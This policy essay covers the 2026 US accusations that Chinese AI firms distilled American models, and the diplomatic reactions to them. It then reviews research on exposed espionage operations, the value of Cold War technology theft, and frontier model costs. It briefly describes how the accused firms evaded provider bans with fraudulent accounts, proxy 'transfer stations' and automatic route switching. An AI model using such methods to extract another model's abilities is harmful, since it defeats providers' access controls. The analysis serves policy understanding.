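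Distillation takes many requests. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba of conducting about 28.8 million interactions with its Claude models between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). Anthropic said they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts and that this was the largest distillation attack it knew of against the company.

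Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the whole model, which he could run without training anything, strip of its safeguards and keep using whatever the owner did. A company that distils a model, by contrast, gets only the abilities that show up in the answers it collects. It also needs a capable model of its own and enough computing power to train it, and it has to start again when a better model comes out. While the copying is still going on, the owner can notice unusual traffic, close accounts or change what the model reveals. A single theft of weights might not give the owner that chance.

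Neither hacking nor copying an AI model requires a diplomat. A firm can distil a model from its own offices by buying access through intermediaries. An embassy or consular officer could be more useful to an intelligence service that wants the model's weights, because the officer could help recruit an insider.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models had just startled investors, had distilled OpenAI's models. The White House took up the issue in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign actors were using "industrial-scale" campaigns to release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came shortly before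 President Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to push for economic concessions.

By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts the American technology that foreign companies can buy. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Many of the firms, such as the memory chip maker CXMT, probably had nothing to do with distillation.

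The threats became more specific in July. On the 21st the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Fox News that the United States could impose sanctions over the "theft" of American models. He said officials were finding the "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and would look at the matter "in the coming days or weeks". The next day Kratsios accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The administration claimed Moonshot had used the results in its new model, Kimi K3.

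Several researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). But a company can do original work and also copy from a competitor.

On 8 September, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cyber security agency) and the FBI made a fuller accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and argued that distillation was the core of their development work, "not merely a supplement" to it.

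| Company | When | American models it allegedly copied from | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 | Step 4 |
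| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Not specified |

The agencies also described how the companies hid. They used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around the American firms' ban on Chinese users, spread their requests over several providers, and switched routes automatically when one stopped working. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the company-level detail unusually specific.

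Some of that detail is careless. The agencies said DeepSeek did its copying for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 after mid-2025, so the dates may be wrong rather than the accusation. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and use, so copying it is hard to describe as extracting restricted technology.

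The three agencies thought the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse any Chinese official of ordering the copying. This is a much weaker charge than the one against the SVR over SolarWinds.

They advised American AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another and "subtly alter responses" to users suspected of distillation. Altering responses resembles Gus Weiss's 1982 plan to let Line X collect altered products, because in both cases the thief can no longer trust what he has taken. An AI company can do this without an intelligence service's help, but it risks giving worse answers to honest customers it wrongly suspects.

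### China's reply and the September summit

Beijing replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. It said China would take unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

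Both governments were then preparing for Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, which produced the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would start by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that trade and military talks would also continue. The two sides extended their trade truce by only two months and left technology restrictions for the next round of talks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also listed technology competition among the issues the leaders had not resolved.

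On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees accused Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap" in AI. One of the report's five groups of recommendations, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up only about a page, compared with about five pages on sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

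The report makes 12 recommendations, including building an American alternative to the Chinese models, testing Chinese models systematically, and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Chinese companies would lose customers under these measures, but Chinese diplomats would not be affected.

### Why nobody has been expelled over copied models

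As of 5 December 2026, neither government had publicly expelled a diplomat or closed a consulate over the copying of AI models. The United States could have asked an official to leave quietly, as it did with many Soviet officials during the Cold War, but nothing suggests it did.

The simplest explanation is that the accused are private companies. Expelling a Chinese science attaché because engineers at Moonshot opened false accounts would be legal, but it would punish someone with no known connection to the copying. The United States closed the Houston consulate in 2020 even though much of the consulate's known technology work consisted of legal deals between companies, but officials could at least point to things that people at the consulate had done. No official has publicly linked distillation to a Chinese embassy or consulate.

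It is also unclear whether distillation is theft. The three agencies called it "a legitimate and useful technique" and objected to how Chinese companies got access and how much they took. Breaking a website's terms of use is normally a matter between a company and its customer. The legal status of the models' answers also complicates a claim of theft. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of its models' output, although they forbid using it to develop competing models, and the US Copyright Office holds that copyright does not protect material generated entirely by AI. The false accounts are easier to condemn and might support a fraud charge. But a government that expelled diplomats over distillation would invite an argument about whether anyone had stolen anything, which it could avoid by waiting for a clearer case.

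American officials also disagree about how much harm the copying does. On the day the agencies published their warning, Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he believes that, he has little reason to start a diplomatic quarrel. The House report is much more pessimistic and says that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as cyber security.

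The wish to protect talks with China probably had some effect. Stan reported that the administration held back the Entity List additions in June to avoid friction with Beijing. In October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still not put Chinese AI firms on the list over distillation. But Kratsios's memo came out weeks before Trump went to Beijing, and the agencies' warning came out 16 days before Xi arrived in Washington. The administration seems to have been willing to accuse China before a summit, but not to impose a penalty that might have spoiled it.

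That restraint ended, at least on chips, on 19 November, when a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The United States took this step while the trade truce was still in force, even though it risked more than expelling a few diplomats would have. Protecting the talks was therefore presumably not its only consideration. More likely, officials thought restrictions on computing power would slow Chinese AI companies more than a dispute over embassy staff would.

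Early reports suggest they were right. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. The sources are anonymous, and Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate the damage.

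Trade restrictions have limits too. Z.AI had been on the Entity List since January 2025, but the three agencies accused it of copying billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. The listing made it harder for Z.AI to buy American chips but did not stop it from reaching an American model through an intermediary. Blocking that route depends mostly on the AI companies. In October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which Zhou says makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

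## How often an exposed operation damages relations

Governments that catch a foreign spy usually deal with the spy without doing much harm to the wider relationship. In *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, Taylor (2025) rated how much each of 174 operations exposed between 1985 and April 2020 damaged relations between the two states. The damage was negligible or minor in about 85 percent of them.

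Twenty-eight countries carried out the operations, which range from recruiting agents and hacking to sabotage and assassination. China carried out the most, with 53. Eleven of all the cases come from the documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Taylor left out two other cases, including the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2013. The consequences of those killings could have been anything from negligible to catastrophic.

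Taylor's scale adapts the risk tables that agencies use when they decide whether to approve an operation.

| Rating | Typical response | Typical recovery | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No expulsions, protests or sanctions | None needed | 148 together with minor |
| Minor | Expulsion of those directly involved, routine protest | Days or weeks | See above |
| Significant | Expulsion of other officials, real anger, sanctions on particular people or groups | Months | 16 |
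| Critical | Scores or hundreds of expulsions, closed facilities, measurable economic harm | Years | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Changed alliances, or even war | More than five years | 0 |

Some cases fit more than one row, so Taylor chose the overall rating by judgement. Australia's alleged bugging of government offices in East Timor in 2004, during talks on a maritime boundary, counts as critical although nobody expelled a diplomat. It led to a new treaty that cost Australia a lot of money.

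The 26 significant and critical cases make up 15 percent of the total. Seven of them came from Snowden's leaks, which exposed many operations at once and kept the story in the news for months. Without the Snowden cases, the share falls to 19 of 163 cases, or 12 percent. Taylor found only a few catastrophic cases in the past 120 years, such as Serbian intelligence's support for the men who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914.

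### What made an exposure serious

How bad the operation looked to the target state mattered most. Taylor classed an operation as "more egregious" if it involved violence or destruction, interfered in politics, targeted a national leader, or broke some other strong norm. Seventeen of the 26 serious cases were in this class, compared with 9 percent of the other cases. This means that roughly 17 of 30 egregious operations, more than half, had serious outcomes, compared with nine of the other 144 or so, or 6 percent.

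The critical cases include France's bombing of the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in New Zealand in 1985, which killed a crew member, and Israel's attempt to poison a Hamas leader in Jordan in 1997. Others are Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, and American eavesdropping on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. But Mexico reacted mildly when it learned that the NSA had read its president's email. Germany also did very little in 2007, when Chinese military hackers reportedly broke into the chancellery's computers. Merkel was visiting Beijing that week, China's premier expressed regret, and the two governments announced new economic cooperation.

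Spying on an ally was riskier than spying on a neutral state. About 21 percent of the cases between allies were serious, meaning critical or significant, compared with 6 percent of those between neutrals. The share between adversaries was 12.5 percent, about twice that for neutrals. In *Not so risky after all* (2025), a summary of the research in The Strategist, Taylor writes that spying on adversaries was less damaging than spying on neutrals, but this is true only of the critical cases, of which two involved neutrals and none involved adversaries.

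Relative power mattered less than Taylor expected. About 16 percent of cases were serious when the target was the weaker state, 15 percent when the two states were about equal, and 10 percent when the target was the stronger state. Small countries such as Greece, Ecuador and El Salvador spied on the United States with almost no consequences for relations.

Publicity is harder to interpret. Persistent, wide coverage accompanied 83 percent of the serious cases and 10 percent of the others, but Taylor concludes that the coverage mostly followed from the damage. This is plausible because a long diplomatic quarrel gives journalists more to report. Coverage can also cause damage. A code clerk at the Japanese consulate in Shanghai killed himself in 2004 after Chinese intelligence officers tried to blackmail him, and Japan's government said nothing publicly until the press broke the story 19 months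 later.

Taylor also advises exposed states against loud denials, because states denied the charge in 68 percent of the serious cases and 41 percent of the others. But a government has more reason to deny a murder than to deny intercepting communications, so the denials themselves may have done no harm.

### The cases closest to technology theft

None of the ten critical cases concerned stolen technology. Three Chinese hacking cases against the United States were significant, and two of them concerned technology: the 2014 charges against Unit 61398 and the 2018 charges over jet engine data. The third, the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, was a theft of personal records.

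At least 15 other technology cases in Taylor's case file for *Bilateral consequences* (2025) did only negligible or minor damage to relations, and nearly all of them relied on people instead of hacking. Noshir Gowadia, who had helped design the B-2 bomber, sold stealth technology to China and was sentenced to 32 years in prison. Greg Chung, an engineer at Boeing, was sentenced to more than 15 years for passing on space and military aviation secrets. Taylor found no specific American action against China in either case.

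In four of the 15 cases the target state responded, but only slightly. In 1987 a Soviet diplomat in Japan obtained information on aerospace technology from a business executive. The diplomat left at Japan's insistence, and Moscow expelled two Japanese executives in return. In 2005 Russia arrested the head of a company accused of acquiring missile-related technology for China, along with two colleagues, but quietly asked their Chinese contacts to leave. The other two cases involved France. According to FBI officials, French intelligence had agents inside IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning in 1992. Washington and Paris had already reached a "gentleman's agreement" on commercial espionage in 1990, and dealt with the matter through their intelligence services.

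Some of the 15 cases are poor evidence of how governments treat technology theft, because it is doubtful that any theft occurred. Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons engineer at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty to one charge of removing data and later received an apology from President Clinton. Valentin Danilov, a Russian scientist who went to prison for giving satellite technology to a Chinese company, maintained that the information was not secret.

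The ratings of the hacking cases are also open to question. The case file quotes the journalist David Sanger's view that China "paid no price" for the personnel breach. Taylor points instead to later criminal charges, including those against four members of the Chinese military over a similar breach at the credit company Equifax. The personnel breach's rating seems to reflect the size of the theft more than any damage to relations. The jet engine case led to charges and one extradition, but apparently to no expulsions or sanctions.

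The rating of the 2014 case is easier to defend, because the charges led China to suspend a joint working group. If the other two cases were rated minor, the overall share of serious cases would fall only from 15 to 14 percent, but the study would have just one serious case of technology theft.

Ordinary spying through human agents was the safest kind of operation. More than 98 percent of these cases did negligible or minor damage to relations, and none did critical damage. They made up 9 percent of the serious cases, or about two of the 26. These were probably the cases of Robert Hanssen and of Jonathan Pollard, an American who spied for Israel. Taylor describes both as intelligence coups large enough to alarm any target. Pollard worked for an Israeli service that collected military technology, and his case caused friction between the United States and Israel for three decades, so a large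 enough theft can do serious damage without any violence.

### What the ratings can and cannot support

Operations that become public are not a fair sample of those that governments discover, because states often settle such matters in private or ignore them, as Taylor acknowledges. The hidden cases probably did less harm to relations, so 15 percent is likely too high for all discovered operations. The bias is especially strong for hacking. Eavesdropping and hacking made up 43 percent of the serious cases, but they look more dangerous than they are because minor intrusions rarely reach the newspapers. Some cases rated negligible may also have ended in an unannounced expulsion, but that would seldom change the share of serious cases, because expelling only the people involved counts as minor.

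Taylor also knew how each case had ended when judging how egregious the operation was. As Taylor admits, an operation is more likely to look egregious after it has caused a crisis, so the link between egregiousness and crisis is probably weaker than the percentages suggest. Some link probably remains, because a bombing or a poisoning would look egregious to anyone. The data also appears to contain at least one error, since the case file lists 342 Russians expelled over the Skripal poisoning. That is more than twice the usual count, perhaps because it includes the Western diplomats whom Russia expelled in reply.

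The largest expulsions over technology, Britain's in 1971 and France's in 1983, came before the first year the study covers. Taylor also left out Cold War cases between the United States and the Soviet Union, which repeatedly expelled each other's officials. The Houston consulate closed three months after the study's cut-off. These omissions make serious consequences look rarer than they have been, at least for large campaigns of technology espionage.

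A more basic problem is that Taylor's measure of severity includes expulsions and closures. If a government expels 50 people over a spying case, the rating rises even if trade and other business carry on as before. The study can therefore show how often governments react strongly, but not whether an expulsion does further harm to relations or makes the spying state more careful. Because it rates relations between governments, it also leaves out what the exposed service loses. The CIA, for example, reportedly suspended almost all its work in France in 1995.

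### Six later cases

Taylor later applied the same method to six cases from after the cut-off. Three did negligible damage to relations: those of a German intelligence officer accused of spying for Russia; a US State Department contractor accused of passing secrets, apparently to Ethiopia; and a former American ambassador who had spied for Cuba. The prosecution of a Bulgarian politician accused of spying for Russia did minor damage. The Chinese balloon that crossed North America in 2023 did significant damage, because the US secretary of state cancelled a visit to Beijing and Washington sanctioned six Chinese firms.

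Taylor rates the damage in the sixth case as critical for Canada and minor for the United States. Canada accused India of killing a Sikh separatist in British Columbia in 2023, and American prosecutors charged an Indian man with trying to arrange a similar murder in New York, which the authorities had foiled. Relations between India and Canada nearly broke down. India threatened to withdraw immunity from 41 Canadian diplomats, and in October 2024 each country expelled six of the other's diplomats. The United States raised the matter with India but otherwise did little. Taylor suggests that the two countries' interests explain the difference better than their power does. The United States wanted India as a partner, whereas Canada had less at stake and a politically influential Sikh community.

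Two of the six cases had serious outcomes, a much higher rate than 15 percent, but Taylor picked the cases for their variety, so this is not a reason to revise the estimate. The cases are more useful for testing the explanations, and the murder in Canada supports the view that violence matters most. None of the six concerned technology theft, and Taylor did not include the Netherlands' expulsion of two Russian officers in December 2020 or the SolarWinds hack. On Taylor's scale, the damage would probably be minor in the Dutch case and significant in the SolarWinds case.

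### Exposure and armed conflict

In *Exposing Espionage*, a doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University, Mark Flowers (2025) tested whether the exposure of human spying made fatal conflict between states more likely. Flowers used 4,694 newspaper articles to build a dataset of exposures from 1946 to 2010, and analyzed it with a statistical model that separates changes over time from lasting differences between the units it compares. The analysis found no correlation between exposures and fatal conflict.

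Flowers found some evidence that states were more likely to threaten or display force in the 90 and 180 days after an exposure, but the effect faded with time. One of the dissertation's explanations, that a state cannot recover lost information by force, applies particularly well to technology. Flowers also argues that governments prefer responses less risky than escalation, and that deniability gives both sides a way to avoid it.

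Fatal conflicts are rare, so a small effect would be hard to detect, and the lack of a correlation does not prove that exposure never contributes to a fatal conflict. But the result comes from a separate dataset and agrees with Taylor, who found no catastrophic case. Flowers did not measure expulsions or consulate closures, and the data do not cover hacking or anything after 2010.

### A fair estimate for a planner

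An official planning to recruit one engineer at a foreign company could reasonably expect a chance of about 2 percent that exposure would seriously damage relations. That figure comes from all of Taylor's human spying cases, because the technology cases alone are too few to confirm it. Even if the true risk were 10 percent, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no serious outcome in 15 cases. The official should also expect to lose any handler who works from the embassy, which the 2 percent figure excludes because such an expulsion counts only as minor.

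Neither study provides a usable rate for large hacking operations. Taylor's 15 percent mixes hacking with murder and routine spying, and most small intrusions never become public. A planner could fairly conclude that a serious response is possible but far from certain. After hackers broke into its parliament's computers in 2019, Australia declined to name a culprit, reportedly to protect its trade with China. Operations that destroy something or kill someone are riskier, because more than half of the egregious cases damaged relations.

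Taylor concludes that governments can "lean into" intelligence operations. This may be sound advice for a single, ordinary operation, but it is less safe for a state that runs hundreds. If each exposure had an independent 2 percent chance of provoking a serious response, 20 exposures would have a one in three chance of provoking at least one. In practice the risks are probably not independent, because grievances accumulate. Taylor notes that Washington reacted more strongly to Chinese espionage after 2014, following three decades of muted responses. If the Houston closure had no single trigger, as US officials said, a study of individual operations could easily have missed it even with a later cut-off.

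## What expulsion costs compared with what stolen technology is worth

Expelling diplomats over stolen technology harms the spying state but does not get the technology back. Whether the prospect of expulsion deters a theft depends on how that harm compares with the value of the technology, and on how likely expulsion is. Governments do not publish how much expulsions harm their intelligence services, so any account of the harm rests mostly on reasoning. The evidence on what stolen technology was worth is better, at least for the Cold War.

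### What the spying state loses

An intelligence service that loses officers to expulsion must train replacements, often in a difficult language, and give them plausible careers as diplomats. Officers who can judge a radar design are even harder to find. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the KGB's technology branch, Directorate T, probably had about 1,000 officers, of whom nearly 300 worked abroad, and most of those had scientific training. Losing even 20 of the 300 at once would have hurt the directorate. But an expelled officer can still teach recruits, work at headquarters or move to a country that does not share names with the one that expelled him, so the service loses less than the full cost of his training.

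The expelled officer's sources may be harder to replace. Another officer can take over some of them or meet them abroad, but others will lose their nerve or their access. The loss depends heavily on which sources they are. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, found that sources in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, differed enormously in how much they supplied. Half supplied four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989, nearly 3 percent of all the scientific and technical information in the database. Expelling Froebel early would have deprived East Germany of a great deal of material, though not necessarily its best. Industries in which productive sources stopped reporting received less stolen information over the next three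 years, so the Stasi does not seem to have replaced them quickly.

If the host refuses replacements for expelled officers, the spying state loses their work for as long as the posts stay empty. The length of the vacancy can matter more than the number of people expelled. The state loses less work if 50 officers are replaced within six months than if 20 posts stay empty for a decade.

The spying state also loses ordinary diplomatic and consular work, because some of the people expelled are real diplomats and even undercover officers usually do part of their official jobs. Some of that work may involve technology. The Soviet Ministry of Foreign Trade handled about 15 percent of the Soviet arms industry's requests for Western technology that were met, and it tried to buy openly most of what it was asked for. Expelling Soviet trade officials could therefore disrupt legal purchases as well as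 theft.

### Counting only what the theft adds

Only some of these losses should be compared with the value of the stolen technology. The right measure is the difference between what happens after the theft and what would have happened without it.

If an expelled officer was due to go home in six months, his service loses only six months of his work and has to replace him slightly early. His salary is not part of the loss, because the service would have paid it anyway. If the host was about to expel him over something else, the theft adds almost nothing to the loss. Only part of Russia's loss from the American expulsions of April 2021 was due to the SolarWinds hack, since Washington was punishing other offences at the same time.

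An officer also loses much of his usefulness once the host's counterintelligence service identifies him, which may be years before the host asks him to leave. Expelling an officer the host already follows everywhere therefore does less damage than expelling one who still works freely. The expulsion also shows the spying state which of its officers the host had identified and, by omission, which it may have missed.

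A theft can add to a grievance that leads to a harsher response years later, as may have happened before the Houston closure. The spying state should count part of the harm from that response as a result of the theft, though it would struggle to say how much.

### Why a used-up threat deters less

A government can threaten to expel only officers who are still in the country. By 2024 Britain knew of no Russian military intelligence officers left there. If that service had then stolen a British engine design, Britain could not have punished it by expelling its officers. It could have expelled ordinary Russian diplomats, but this would mainly have hurt trade and visa work, and Russia would probably have expelled as many Britons.

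Later expulsions also hurt less because the spying state has found other ways to obtain technology. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used brokers and allied intelligence services. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes a West German broker, Richard Mueller, who at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries and bought embargoed computers and chip-making equipment for Moscow. He met his Soviet contacts in Moscow, so expelling trade officials from Bonn would have done little to stop him. Polish intelligence ran William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft in California, and passed what he supplied to the Soviet Union. Expelling every Soviet officer in the United States would not have removed his Polish handlers.

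Deterrence also requires the spying state to believe that its officers can stay if it refrains from theft, because a state that expects to lose them anyway has no reason to hold back. Two aims of expulsion therefore conflict. A host that wants to disrupt spying should remove the officers now, but one that wants to deter the next theft should leave some in place so that it can still threaten to expel them.

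The threat of further expulsions keeps some force even when only a few officers remain in a country. Each of them may be worth more to their service than the average officer was before, because the service will try to keep its best sources supplied. The threat also recovers if the host lets new officers in, and it is nearly intact against a state that has lost few people, such as China in the United States.

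### The Soviet ministries' own estimates

The 1985 paper is the best-known attempt to put figures on the value of stolen technology. The Pentagon released it without naming the agency that prepared it. In a covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence told a recipient that "you may find the graphics and style familiar", which suggests that the CIA wrote it.

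The figures for how much Western technology saved the Soviet Union come from Soviet officials. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) oversaw Soviet weapons production. Designers in 12 industries sent it requests for Western documents and equipment, and it passed the approved requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. Each year the industries reported what they had received and how much research money it had saved them, and the VPK added up the results for the Soviet leadership. Western intelligence obtained some of the data, probably in part from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who spied for France.

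Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests. They acquired about 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents, and the industries used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. The industries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs over the five years. The savings for 1980 alone were about 400 million rubles, which the paper equates to $640 million of American research. That 1980 figure covered only part of what the collectors had acquired.

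The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in these figures. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look important, and the figures probably covered running costs such as salaries but not buildings and machinery. The paper still considers the estimates conservative. The American government also had a reason to favor high estimates, because it was pressing its allies for tighter export controls.

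The VPK reserved about 500 million rubles a year for buying Western equipment and documents, more than the 400 million it recorded as saved in 1980. The comparison is rough, since the VPK may not have spent the whole reserve and the savings figure was incomplete, but it suggests that saving money was not the main benefit. The paper also estimates that about 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, so much of the benefit came from material that nobody had to steal, though companies or export laws restricted some of it.

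### Money, time and military advantage

The value of a theft depends on what one measures, as the documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar show. Soviet officials estimated that the documents saved them research that would have cost $55 million in the United States in 1980, or about $200 million in today's money. They also thought the documents had saved about five years of development. Soviet engineers also used them to draw up specifications for equipment to jam the F-18's radar. The savings do not include this military benefit, which could have mattered a great deal in a war.

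The value of the time a theft saves can differ widely from the money it saves. A rich state might pay ten times the research cost to have a weapon five years earlier, while a state with no urgent need for it would value the theft at little more than the salaries it avoided paying. Faster research also does not always produce a weapon sooner. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Western technology cut some Soviet research projects by two to five years, but the Soviet Union still took about as long to field advanced weapons. It built more sophisticated weapons instead.

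The strategic value of stolen technology depends on what it lets a state do to its rivals or prevent them from doing. That value can be high even when the research cost little, and it can disappear if the owner discovers the theft and changes the design.

### East Germany's stolen productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measured the benefit of espionage by looking at what happened to East German industry afterwards. Their data came from a Stasi database that survived the collapse of East Germany by luck. It recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that sources supplied between 1968 and 1989, each with a date and keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". They used the keywords to match the information to 16 industries.

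They then compared the productivity of each industry in East and West Germany, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and equipment. Their main equation, in simplified form, is:

*change in the West–East gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received over the past three years ÷ output) + other factors*

The other factors include patents, the size of the gap at the start, and lasting differences between industries and between years. If espionage helped East Germany catch up, ρ should be negative, and in the 2017 version it was −0.049. At that value, an industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, a typical difference in the data, narrowed its gap by about 7 percentage points.

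The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were going to catch up anyway, so the two economists repeated the analysis using only the flow of information they would have expected from sources already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before its priorities changed. They also tried using the loss of productive sources. Both methods gave a larger effect than the original analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant. The economists also looked for a link between the stolen information and productivity in 18 other developed countries, which did not receive it, and found none overall.

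The final version, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), concludes that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. That is a substantial benefit, but West German industry was still nearly three times as productive in 1989.

The size of the estimate changed a good deal between drafts. The 2017 figures imply a reduction of about 6 percent, while another working paper from that year put it at 10.3 percent, according to ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank. With only 16 industries, such results can depend heavily on choices about method. The direction of the effect was much more stable. It stayed the same, for instance, when Glitz and Meyersson left out electronics and computers, by far the Stasi's main target.

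Most of the benefit came from a few excellent items. Stasi evaluators gave their top rating to only 2.8 percent of the items they graded, and these had a much larger effect than items with middling ratings. Items with low ratings also seemed to help, which suggests that the evaluators were not always good judges. Espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers in those industries could use what they received.

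Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, so the theft also seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, thought this made the programme a failure in the end. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin uses the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to argue that the Stasi wasted considerable time and resources and helped the economy less than its reputation suggests.

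One draft's estimate of a return of more than 500 to one, based on an €11 million programme yielding €5.8 billion, is not safe to use. The cost figure appears to be the foreign intelligence branch's operating budget, which was too small to have included most of its salaries, and Glitz and Meyersson themselves warn that reliable cost data do not exist.

The East German results do not transfer easily to other countries. A Western embargo kept East Germany from buying much of what it stole, and its spies shared a language with their main target. The study also measures what the thief gained rather than what the victim lost. The effect on West German productivity was close to zero, probably because the two countries' firms hardly competed. A modern company whose stolen designs end up with a direct competitor could lose much more.

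### What a frontier AI model costs

No 2026 figure covers the full cost of developing one frontier AI model, but several figures give a range. The narrowest covers only the final training run, which produces the finished weights. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to show that the most expensive run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

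The final training run is a small part of the work of developing an AI model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share was also low at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (23 percent) and Z.AI (12 percent).

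Spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But that total includes the cost of running models for customers, who brought in $17 billion of revenue that quarter, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. The whole $10 billion is therefore not the price of one set of weights.

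Stealing a technology may save the thief less than the owner spent developing it, because a company that is behind can skip many experiments once the leaders have shown what works. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year. For such a company, stealing a leading model might save hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions. The theft could still be worth far more than that, because chip restrictions put such a company in a position somewhat like East Germany's under the embargo. A Chinese company that cannot get enough advanced chips may be unable to train an equal model at any price.

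A thief who stole a model's weights would still lack the training data, the software and the experience of the people who built it, so the weights would help less with building a successor than with using the model itself. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model on a useful scale.

### How stolen weights lose value

An AI model becomes outdated much faster than a fighter radar. The Soviet Union expected some of its savings from the technology it obtained in 1980 to benefit weapons of the 1990s. A company that steals a model's weights may be able to buy or download something as good within a year.

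Competition drives this decline. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-range models delivered 90 percent of the ability of the most expensive ones at a sixth of the cost. The blogger Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, estimates that the price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. He argues that companies that stay ahead keep their value even as individual models lose theirs.

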